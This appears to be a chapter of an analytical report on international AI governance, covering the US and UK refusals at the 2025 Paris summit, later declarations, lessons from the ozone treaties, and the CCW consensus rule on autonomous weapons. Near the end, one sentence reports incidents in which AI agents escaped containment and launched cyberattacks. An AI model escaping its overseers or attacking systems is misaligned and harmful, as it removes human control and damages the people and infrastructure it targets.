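On 11 February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, and France published it without them. Either government could have blocked such a statement in the CCW, which decides by consensus, but the Paris statement was open to endorsement by individual governments, so the two could only withhold their own names.

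A declaration commits only the governments that sign it, so each refusal reduces its coverage. How much this matters depends on who refuses. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London think tank RUSI, notes that the United States and the United Kingdom host most of the leading companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. A major power's refusal also weakens the declaration's authority, because later critics can point out that the country never agreed to it.

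While officials are still drafting the text, a government can also threaten not to sign it. The threat works only if the host wants the signature more than the disputed wording.

The Paris statement asked so little of its signatories that American and British signatures would hardly have changed what AI companies did. The two refusals reduced the statement's authority more than its coverage. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* called it "weakened" by the two absences, and the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* suggested that the refusals might matter more than the declaration.

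### Twelve days with almost no changes

Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January that is almost identical in wording to the final text. The version EU officials circulated on 7 February differs in one sentence, about "mapping" existing areas of AI governance. In the leaked draft and the final statement, signatories instead take note of discussions in other forums.

The refusals were therefore fairly predictable. Transformer doubted that the Trump administration would sign a text focused on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told the publication that signing would not be in the administration's interests, and that the UK should "strongly consider also declining to sign" if the US refused.

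The first list of signatories, in the Élysée's release of 11 February, has 58 country entries but includes Estonia twice, so it contains 57 states. It also has 15 other entries, among them UNESCO, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. These may help explain why published totals vary. Hallam reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) that China signed, to the surprise of some observers.

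According to RUSI, several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Four others are missing from the list of signatories, but some may not have attended or may not have decided in time, and the Élysée expected more signatures after the summit.

### Vance's speech and the reported American objections

The American vice-president, JD Vance, addressed the summit on its second day and left before the closing speeches. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, criticised the EU's laws on privacy and online platforms, and promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".

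None of the passages that news organisations quoted from Vance's speech concerns the statement that other governments were signing, and the statement does not mention the EU laws he attacked. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that Vance even said the world needed "international regulatory regimes", provided they fostered AI rather than strangled it. The speech shows the administration's general attitude, but not which words in the statement it rejected.

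The evidence for the American objections comes from press and think-tank accounts. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI cites a report in The Times that the Americans had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.

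If so, France met only the condition on existential risk, which the draft of 30 January had already satisfied. The final text cites UN resolutions and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use.

These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but a speech in New Delhi a year later makes them more credible. In it, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

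### The British explanation

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. It objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address the dangers AI poses to national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

The UK did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Feryal Clark, a technology minister, mentioned another on AI's effects on the workforce. References to sustainability were therefore unlikely to be the main problem for the UK.

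The complaint about national security is easy to understand, because the Paris text had dropped the earlier summits' wording on severe risks. A footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI, but a civilian model can still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests the government cared about national security.

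"Practical clarity on global governance" is vaguer. The British may have wanted firmer plans or distrusted references to UN processes whose results they could not predict. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement.

PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025) reports that a British government source told Reuters the UK had been unable to get certain language amended. Clark confirmed that the negotiators could not agree on all parts of the text.

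In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted removed. The minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer*, 2025). In July, another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), answered a different peer's question about the refusal by letter. She repeated the February explanation almost word for word and did not identify a passage.

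### Did London follow Washington?

In the early afternoon of 11 February, before the summit had ended, the Press Association reported in LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) that the UK was "said to have followed the US". UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. The University of Oxford comment attributed the decision partly to strategic alignment with the United States.

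Downing Street denied this. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The prime minister's spokesperson also said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to take literally, since newspapers were already reporting American concerns about the wording, and it may have been a polite way of declining to discuss another government's decision.

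Four texts from February 2025 to November 2026 give some idea of how closely the UK follows the United States. The last is the declaration on AI safety from Macron's second Paris meeting.

| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Declined | Declined | Signed |
| REAIM summit on military AI at A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
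| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

The UK has signed two of these texts without the United States, so it does not follow Washington as a rule. Both texts deal with security, which is what we would expect if the reasons the UK gave at Paris were sincere.

The UK's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain in this way, because that declaration is even vaguer about global governance and mentions only "potential security aspects". Had the UK applied its Paris standard consistently, it would have refused again. However, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), all the other G7 countries endorsed the declaration, so the UK would have been the only G7 country to stay out.

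The British government may have had real objections at Paris and found them easier to act on because the United States was also refusing to sign. In the 1980s, the UK gave way on power-plant pollution once it was the last state opposed. Another state's refusal can affect a government's decision even if neither asks the other for support.

### Too much for one and too little for the other

In the worked example of five states, a mild enough text keeps the reluctant states in because all five disagree along a single scale. A milder text would not have kept both the United States and the United Kingdom in at Paris. The United States reportedly wanted less in the statement, while the UK said it wanted more. Deleting the references to the environment and the UN might have satisfied Washington, but it would not have given the UK more on national security.

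France might have satisfied both countries by cutting the text on the environment and expanding the text on national security, since the two subjects are separate. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued after the summit that the United States would more readily support a narrow focus on the security risks of the most advanced models.

Even if the statement had been rewritten, the United States and the United Kingdom would still have disagreed about global governance, if the accounts of their objections are right. France and India would also have had to give up much of what they wanted from the summit. A late rewrite would have been awkward because EU governments had already endorsed the statement.

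The Paris statement is a poor example of a lowest-common-denominator outcome. France evidently did not need the consent of the United States and the United Kingdom, since it published the statement without their signatures and kept the wording that reportedly bothered the Americans.

The text's omission of severe risks more likely came from France, the host, than from an attempt to win over the United States and United Kingdom. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". If France had softened the text to win the two countries over, it would presumably have started by cutting "inclusive" and "sustainable", which are in the title. The least willing signatories may also have limited the text, though the drafts do not show this.

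### A declaration the United States could endorse

On 20 February 2026, Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". He also advised other countries against "purely symbolic" international efforts. The next day India released the declaration, which the United States had endorsed.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the declaration sets no binding rules. Its endorsers promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", and the text repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Brookings concluded that Washington may support non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global institutions.

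The New Delhi text also omits the terms "inclusive", "sustainable" and "United Nations". It mentions AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but mainly to recommend efficiency. Most of what the United States reportedly objected to at Paris was gone, although India did not necessarily remove it at American request.

"Purely symbolic" is a fair description of the declaration, so Kratsios's own advice was a reason not to endorse it. Diplomatic courtesy may have mattered more, since it would have been odd for the United States to reject its host's main document a day after releasing a separate AI declaration with India. That bilateral declaration, released on the day of Kratsios's speech, promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

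### Fewer signatures at A Coruña

Two weeks earlier, 35 of the 85 countries at the REAIM summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed the final document (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters, 2026). The report describes this as around a third, but it is about 41%.

The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45 endorsers, but the United States and China were still not among them. If all 45 attended, they made up slightly more than half of the participants. Most attending states did not sign on the day, but a majority may have endorsed the declaration since.

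Either way, endorsements fell from the earlier REAIM summits. Around 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the texts from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Waldersee leaves China out of the endorsers of both texts, but China endorsed the 2023 call to action.

The A Coruña document was not binding either. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". It accepted the military use of AI, and opens by recognising that such technology, used responsibly, "can and should contribute to international peace and security" (REAIM, 2026).

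Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, as one would expect given the trade-off between breadth and depth. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

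Delegates said that, in addition to the content of the text, tensions between the United States and its European allies and uncertainty about where those relations were heading had made some countries hesitant to sign. The opt-in example assumes that each state decides independently of the others. If some governments hesitate because a major power is staying out, its refusal deprives the text of more than one signature.

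### What a missing signature tells other governments

A refusal can be useful because it exposes a disagreement that vaguer wording would hide. When the Paris summit opened, the Trump administration was three weeks old, and others still had to guess at parts of its position on international AI agreements. After Vance's speech, Russell Wald of Stanford University told Reuters that American policy had clearly shifted away from safety.

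If France had obtained an American signature by making the statement even vaguer, the shift would have been less obvious. The New Delhi list has this problem, because it does not show that one of the endorsers had rejected global governance of AI the day before.

The argument against refusing to sign is that a summit declaration is valuable mainly as evidence of agreement, which a prominent country's absence undermines. According to CSIS, the two countries' refusals dominated the news from Paris. Some European officials told the think tank that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing commitments at the UN and elsewhere. But the summits continued, and both countries endorsed the next declaration.

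Refusals are also hard to interpret. In the UN working group on information security, the United States joined the consensus in July 2025 but dissociated itself from four paragraphs, so other governments knew what it opposed. At Paris, states could only sign the whole statement or decline to sign. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the text extremely vague, so even a government that wanted much stronger rules had a reason to refuse. Without a published explanation, nobody could have told such a government apart from one that wanted no rules at all.

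The greater danger is probably that later hosts will weaken their declarations to gain signatories. India delayed its declaration by a day, and its IT minister explained, "We are just trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). The declaration had more than 70 signatories at that point and 88 when India published it. A host that measures success by this number has every reason to write something nobody will refuse. Spain collected about half as many names, but its list at least shows which governments would publicly accept human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

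## Whether weak agreements lead to stronger ones

Diplomats who settle for a weak text often defend it as a first step. Treaty supporters in Geneva made a version of this argument when they called the expert group's weakened report a sufficient basis for negotiations. Critics reply that some governments sign weak texts to avoid going further.

An early agreement can define terms, so that later negotiators do not have to argue again about what they are regulating. It can also create a body that collects evidence, and a procedure for adding obligations once that evidence is available. In the five-state example, E would accept a framework that imposes no obligations, and E may be willing to accept more by the time the others propose something stricter.

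### How the ozone treaties became strict

The usual example is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), the parties promised to take unspecified "appropriate measures" and to cooperate on research. The convention did not require any state to cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that scientists suspected of destroying ozone.

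The Convention did define terms such as "adverse effects" and "alternative substances", and establish a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties. States had to report the measures they took, and the conference could adopt protocols.

The Montreal Protocol followed two and a half years later, in September 1987. The original text, published in the EU's official journal as the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. States later tightened these limits. The amended text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* set the limit for industrialised countries at zero from 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential.

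They did this mostly through a procedure called adjustment. From 1990, the parties had to assess the limits at least every four years, with the help of expert panels. They could then tighten the limits on any chemical the Protocol already covered. They had to seek consensus first, but as a last resort they could decide by a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The decision bound every party, including those that voted against it. The parties agreed on the first *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) in London that June, and the adjustments entered into force the following March.

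New chemicals needed an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it, while an adjustment bound every party without ratification. According to figures in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000), the Protocol had 170 parties by September 1999, but only 136 had joined the 1990 amendments, 99 the 1992 amendments and 24 the 1997 amendments. The later amendments had had less time to attract members.

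The Protocol also made the stricter rule the default, so the cut to 50% would take effect unless two thirds of the voting parties, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A government that wanted to stop the cut therefore needed a large majority, while in the CCW a government can block rules by withholding its agreement.

Countries that stayed out also stood to lose export markets, because within a year of the Protocol's entry into force its parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Developing countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years, and from 1990 the Protocol's fund helped them pay for those cuts.

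### Why ozone is hard to copy

The Vienna Convention led to the stronger Montreal Protocol partly because it was well drafted, but also because an alarming discovery soon followed it. In May 1985, two months after states adopted the Convention, British scientists reported unexpectedly low ozone levels over Antarctica. News stories about an ozone "hole" increased the pressure for a ban, according to Capital Chemist. Negotiators still had no clear evidence that human activity was responsible, so the Protocol was a precaution.

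Industry also came to support regulation. The United States had already restricted some uses of CFCs, and American companies expected stricter laws at home. They preferred international rules that would also bind their competitors. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, was well placed to sell substitutes. In his review of the treaty's history, Jehn (2026) says producers changed their minds after they had found substitutes. DeSombre puts more weight on regulation, which she thinks first pushed companies to develop substitutes. If Jehn is right, the treaty depended on a technical advance that negotiators could not have arranged.

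The most powerful state also supported the treaty. Carbon Brief reports the argument that the United States was dominant enough at the time to cajole other countries into acting. In the talks on autonomous weapons, however, the United States is one of the objectors.

DeSombre considers the case unusual. The scientific uncertainty was easier to resolve than in most environmental problems, and the chemicals were specific products with fairly limited uses. AI models are general-purpose, and no company sells a harmless substitute for a more capable model.

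Climate change is a less encouraging example of the same design. States agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that Kyoto's emission limits were too generous, but that tightening them would not be enough unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. The CCW has the same structure, but states have not agreed on a protocol for autonomous weapons.

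### Institutions designed to do nothing

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov argues that governments sometimes make weak agreements on purpose, creating institutions that cannot do anything. He calls these "empty institutions". His examples include the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up in 2000 after failing to agree on a forest treaty.

He thinks an empty institution is worse than none. When campaigners ask for a real policy, governments can point to the existing body and answer, "We don't need anything else", as he puts it on the Ecopolitics Podcast. This neutralises the pressure to act and makes inaction look legitimate.

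Dimitrov's argument implies that a body's existence may keep governments from ever being ready to do more, whereas the argument for a weak start assumes that it keeps the subject on their agenda until they are ready.

The main difficulty with his theory is that it depends on intentions, and governments rarely admit to designing a body to fail. The same body may also suit some members because it is weak and others because they hope to strengthen it. But if bodies are judged by results instead, any institution that has not yet achieved much will look empty. A sceptic could have called the Vienna Convention empty in April 1985.

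### Telling a first step from a decoy

Looking at what a body has to do is more practical. A fixed review date forces governments to return to the subject. A staff and budget allow work to continue between meetings. Reporting duties produce information that governments might prefer to withhold, and a procedure for adding obligations lets them expand the agreement without starting again.

A secretariat and regular meetings alone are weak evidence that an agreement will become stronger, since the UN Forum on Forests has both. Compulsory reporting and a working procedure for adopting stricter rules are better signs, because a government that wanted an ineffective institution would have most reason to resist them. The Vienna Convention included both in 1985, though it set no limits on any chemical.

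The table applies these tests to the three main results of the AI summits.

| Test | Ozone treaties, 1985–87 | International AI Safety Report | National AI institutes | Seoul company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | At least every four years from 1990 | New editions in 2025 and 2026, but no treaty requires them | Each government decides | One deadline, the Paris summit |
| Staff | Secretariat serving all parties | Secretariat in the UK's institute | Government staff | No shared staff |
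| Reporting | States report production and trade data | No duty on states or companies | No duty under the declarations | Companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Obligations that can grow | Yes, by majority vote if necessary | It contains none | None under the declarations | Only if each company agrees |

### A scientific report without a decision to inform

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The countries at Bletchley commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and the independent experts had full control over its content.

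That control matters because a government could not remove an inconvenient finding from the report as it could delete a clause from a consensus text. The report also still uses some terms from earlier summits. As Brookings noted, the 2026 edition covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain precautions if its model reaches a given level of capability. Governments had dropped thresholds from their declarations a year earlier.

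However, the report does not lead to any decision. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels reported to governments that had to review their limits and could tighten them. The governments that receive the Safety Report have no common limits to review. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources points out. The hosts of the Paris summit could therefore give it little attention without breaking any rule. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained in a RUSI commentary, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, that the summit had "sidelined" its scientists.

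The series also relies heavily on the UK government, however. The UK commissioned it and provides the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. This has protected the series from the changing interests of summit hosts, but it could suffer serious damage if the UK government lost interest.

The report depended on the summits more than the other two results did. A single government could have paid for a similar review, but 29 countries would have been less likely to nominate advisers to it. But the report depended on the meeting rather than the declaration's wording, and it continued even though two declarations hardly mentioned its subject.

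The United Nations has since created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes its warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This warning counts against waiting for evidence before strengthening a weak agreement. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the earlier report may have helped lead to the panel. But the UN created the panel through its own process, which shows that governments could create such a body without the summit declarations.

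### Institutes that answer to their own governments

The UK and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. Both institutes still exist under new names that omit the word "safety". The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, as of March 2026, still convened an international network of such institutes.

The institutes have lasted longer than the summits' wording on severe risks, probably because they are useful to the governments that pay for them. A government that worries about cyberattacks wants to know what a new model can do, whatever it thinks of global governance. The British institute grew out of a task force the government set up months before the Bletchley summit, so it could well have existed without a declaration. The summit gave the British and American governments an occasion to announce their institutes,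 and may have led them to act sooner.

By 2026 governments were intervening in ways no declaration had asked for. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. These requests had more immediate effect on companies than anything in the four summit texts.

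Unpublished national tests and governments' separate deals with developers do little to build an international agreement. In August, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Other governments cannot adopt or criticise the framework if they have not seen it. Some governments have made their own arrangements with developers. In June, South Korea became the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI, IANS reported. Such deals may give a government useful access, but they don't oblige it to share the results with others.

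### Company promises that keep being replaced

At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit explaining how they would manage severe risks. Their document, which was separate from the governments' declarations, was stronger than most of what governments signed because it had a deadline and committed companies to something outsiders could check.

The hosts of the Paris summit left follow-up out of the programme, according to RUSI. Companies that had missed the deadline did not have to explain why, and those that had met it got little credit. The secretariat of the ozone treaties, by contrast, collected each party's figures every year, whether or not the next host was interested.

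Some of the frameworks would have existed anyway, since Anthropic published one in September 2023 and OpenAI in December, both before the Seoul summit. The summit probably made the most difference to companies that had not yet written one, and it set a precedent for later texts such as the Paris Call.

Companies have also made promises outside the summits. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined a White House commitment that provides for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, several leading developers accepted ten principles that followed a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

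These promises have become stronger in at least one respect, because independent audits go further than publishing a framework. But the organisers and signatories change each time, and no common body checks whether companies kept one promise before they make the next. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the White House document as a step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

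### Has the pressure to act faded?

Demands for stronger rules grew in 2026, when they should have weakened if the summits were working as decoys. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). In September, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the summits' scientific report, told the UN Security Council that the world had to act now (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

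This is evidence against Dimitrov's theory as applied to the summits, but it isn't very strong. Bengio's speech dwelt on recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks, and these might have led to louder demands if there had been no summits or institutes.

The voluntary company commitments fit his theory better. Duball reports that after the September agreement the United States would stick to self-regulation, so promises may be taking the place of law. Self-regulation also removes a condition that helped in the ozone case, where American CFC producers wanted international rules partly because they expected strict rules at home.

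## Whether the consensus rule is the cause

Critics of the CCW blame its consensus rule for the weak mandate of November 2026. Løvold called the final days of the conference a masterclass in how the rule can turn broad support for new law into a lowest-common-denominator outcome. The charge sounds simple, but it rests on four premises:

1. Most states want stronger rules.
2. Consensus allows a few states to stop them.
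3. Another decision rule would produce stronger texts.
4. Stronger texts would change what states do even if the objectors stayed out.

The fourth premise matters only if the other three hold. The charge is also more plausible in a modest form, which is that a decision rule can make an existing disagreement harder to overcome but is not enough to cause failure by itself.

### How many states want stronger rules

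The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) quotes its director as saying that only about a dozen states oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia. That leaves around fifty UN members on neither side. Opposition was also small in the UN General Assembly, where the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) received 166 votes in favour and 3 against, with 15 abstentions.

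But a government can vote for such a resolution without wanting strong rules. In 2025, 156 states backed a text that called on the CCW parties to complete their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). India (2025) voted for it, thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, and said that the CCW remained the appropriate forum. It also referred approvingly to the expert group's mandate to work by consensus, so it seems content with the rule the critics blame.

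Some support for a treaty may also be insincere. A government that expects Russia to block a treaty can call for one without having to decide whether to join it. Consensus makes this easier, because a reluctant government can keep quiet as long as another objects, while a vote would put its position on record. Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations, found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making, and argues that this was a move towards greater opacity.

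But even if a third of the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted in favour in November had been insincere, the rest would still have made up a slim majority of the CCW, provided all were parties.

The first premise is therefore fairly safe for a treaty on autonomous weapons, although supporters may disagree about what the treaty should prohibit. It is much less safe for other AI rules. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries, about a tenth of the world's governments, called for mandatory testing of frontier models, and the other governments may not want such rules.

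### What a few objectors can stop

One way to test the second premise is to compare an objector's earlier statements with what was later removed from the text. In its position on military AI, published in June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) rejected the concepts of "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective and non-legal, and called it counterproductive to bring ethics into the discussion. By 4 September, the expert group's report on autonomous weapons no longer contained its earlier requirements on these three properties or its mention of ethics.

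Israel had also warned, in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, against treating predictability or reliability as rules of humanitarian law. The Russian paper concerned a different UN discussion, on military AI in general, so it cannot show who struck out which words in Geneva. It does show that at least one party rejected the concepts in principle. Better drafting would therefore probably not have kept them in the text, and under consensus the number of states in favour made no difference.

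Objectors do not always get their way on procedure. At the preparatory meeting for the review conference in September 2026, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental participants would keep to their specialities and accuse no state party. Otherwise, it said, the confirmation would be "null and void". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair took note of Russia's remarks, promised to uphold the rights of delegations and asked whether the committee wished to confirm the rules. Nobody objected, and the chair avoided either accepting or rejecting Russia's condition. However, Russia had limited its demand to that one meeting, and it pressed much harder in November.

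Varella (2024) wrote in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that the expert group was subject to "minority rule" and could not be further from agreeing on a meaningful outcome. That was too pessimistic about the group's ability to agree on anything, since it adopted a definition and a report two years later. The critics and the Chair still dispute whether the outcome was meaningful.

A better objection to the second premise is that Russia's aims are the real obstacle. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes Russia's consistent position that existing law is enough, a position built on the 2019 guiding principles and a Russian working paper of March 2024. Changing how the CCW takes decisions would not change that position, and Russia could stay out of any protocol the other states adopted.

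Russia's aims explain why it objects, but the consensus rule is why its objection stops the others. Russia also voted against the 2024 General Assembly resolution, which passed anyway. The subject and most of the states were the same, but the decision rule was different. The comparison is imperfect, because governments find it easier to accept a resolution that recommends more talks than a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

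The states in the majority also bear some responsibility. Rosert argues that they could introduce voting in the CCW. Her reading of the rules is open to dispute, but they apparently did not try to do so in November. Some of them have their own reasons for valuing consensus.

### Why some governments defend consensus

The most common defence is about who takes part. Israel's *5th Review Conference CCW* (2016) described the convention as "the only forum which includes all the most relevant actors" and said its achievements therefore have the greatest practical effect on the ground. The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* similarly notes that the CCW's parties include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. The point carries some weight coming from the Netherlands, which chaired the expert group and was not among the states resisting its work.

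However, membership alone does not justify the consensus rule, because the same powers belong to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. The argument also requires that they engage seriously in the CCW because they control its outcomes. Some support for this comes from the United States, which said in its 2024 submission that delegations to the expert group routinely include people with military, technical and legal experience. Governments would have less reason to send such people to a meeting whose results they intended to ignore.

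Defenders of consensus also argue that it protects states in the minority. The Russian Federation says the principle ensures that "the interests of every Member State are taken into account". The United States called the expert group "an inclusive, consensus forum" and warned that efforts elsewhere could lead to fragmentation. In the same submission, it promoted its own Political Declaration on military AI, which it had launched outside the group in 2023, and described the declaration and the group as complementary.

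A state outvoted on a treaty can decline to join, so it seems to need less protection than an outvoted minority in a national parliament, which has to obey the law. The treaty may still harm that state, because foreign suppliers may stop selling components for a banned weapon, and allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations that use it. A large minority of states cannot prevent these effects by staying out.

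The veto can also protect supporters of strict rules. In 2011 the United States and several other military powers backed a CCW protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions and allowed others. About fifty states objected, many of them parties to a separate treaty that already banned nearly all such weapons. They feared that a weaker agreement would make the weapons it allowed look legitimate. The draft failed for lack of consensus, but it might have passed under majority voting.

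The third defence is that under consensus, the states able to break the rules have accepted them. In November 2024 the Russian Federation (2024) argued that the CCW balances humanitarian concerns and national security "through consensus decisions". In a 2026 paper it added that consensus helps to make decisions effective. This is the most serious of the three arguments, because a ban on autonomous weapons that no military power observed would protect few people. But it assumes that consensus leads these powers to accept rules they would otherwise reject, when it may only show which rules they were willing to accept anyway.

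Russia takes the consensus principle further than the other governments do. It wants the topics for future talks on military AI to come only from documents that all states support. It therefore objects to using the Pact for the Future, a general UN agreement from 2024, and three General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI, because some states voted against these texts or distanced themselves from them. By that standard, a single dissenting vote in the Assembly would disqualify a text as a basis for talks elsewhere. This would in effect give every state a veto in the Assembly, where no state has one.

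The paper is not entirely consistent about this, because it supports its view of existing law by citing what "the overwhelming majority of Member States" believe.

Diplomats in Geneva defended the agreement on more practical grounds in November, telling Foulkes that it was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function. That argument is reasonable if the process eventually produces binding rules, as it has before.

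### Treaties that states reached by consensus

Bot Mutiny repeats a claim from the Guardian that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past thirty years. This is true only if rules on clearing up munitions do not count as regulating weapons. The parties last agreed on new restrictions on using a weapon in May 1996, when they strengthened the protocol on mines. In November 2003 they adopted a binding protocol on explosive remnants of war, which deals with clearing up unexploded and abandoned munitions.

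Supporters of a new protocol often cite the ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The parties adopted it by consensus in October 1995, before any army had used such weapons on a large scale, and all five permanent members of the Security Council have accepted it. The United States had resisted such a ban, but its Defense Department renounced the use of these weapons in September 1995.

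The ban on blinding lasers was also narrow. It does not prohibit lasers that measure distances or guide missiles, even if they blind someone by accident. Armies gave up a weapon of limited value and kept the lasers they needed. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies already use them and expect them to be more useful than blinding lasers.

The protocol on explosive remnants shows that a vague mandate can still lead to a binding agreement. In December 2002 the parties told their experts to negotiate an "instrument", without settling whether it would be binding, and within a year they had a binding protocol. The November 2026 mandate also uses the word "instrument", but the 2002 mandate included the word "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept in 2026.

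Consensus also shaped the 2003 protocol, which is useful but leaves parties many ways to avoid acting. They must clear explosives from territory they control "as soon as feasible" and record what they fired "as far as practicable". The protocol's measures for making munitions more reliable are voluntary.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stronger, and its negotiators also needed consensus. For most of the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspections. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections at short notice. In 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep a small stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The negotiators finished the text the following year.

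A vote in 1985 could have produced a treaty that left out the two largest stockpiles, those of the United States and the Soviet Union. Negotiators kept working by consensus instead, and the eventual Chemical Weapons Convention covered both. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023. The end of the Cold War did more to change the superpowers' minds than any rule of procedure, but the case still shows that a consensus forum can produce more than weak texts.

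### Two long deadlocks

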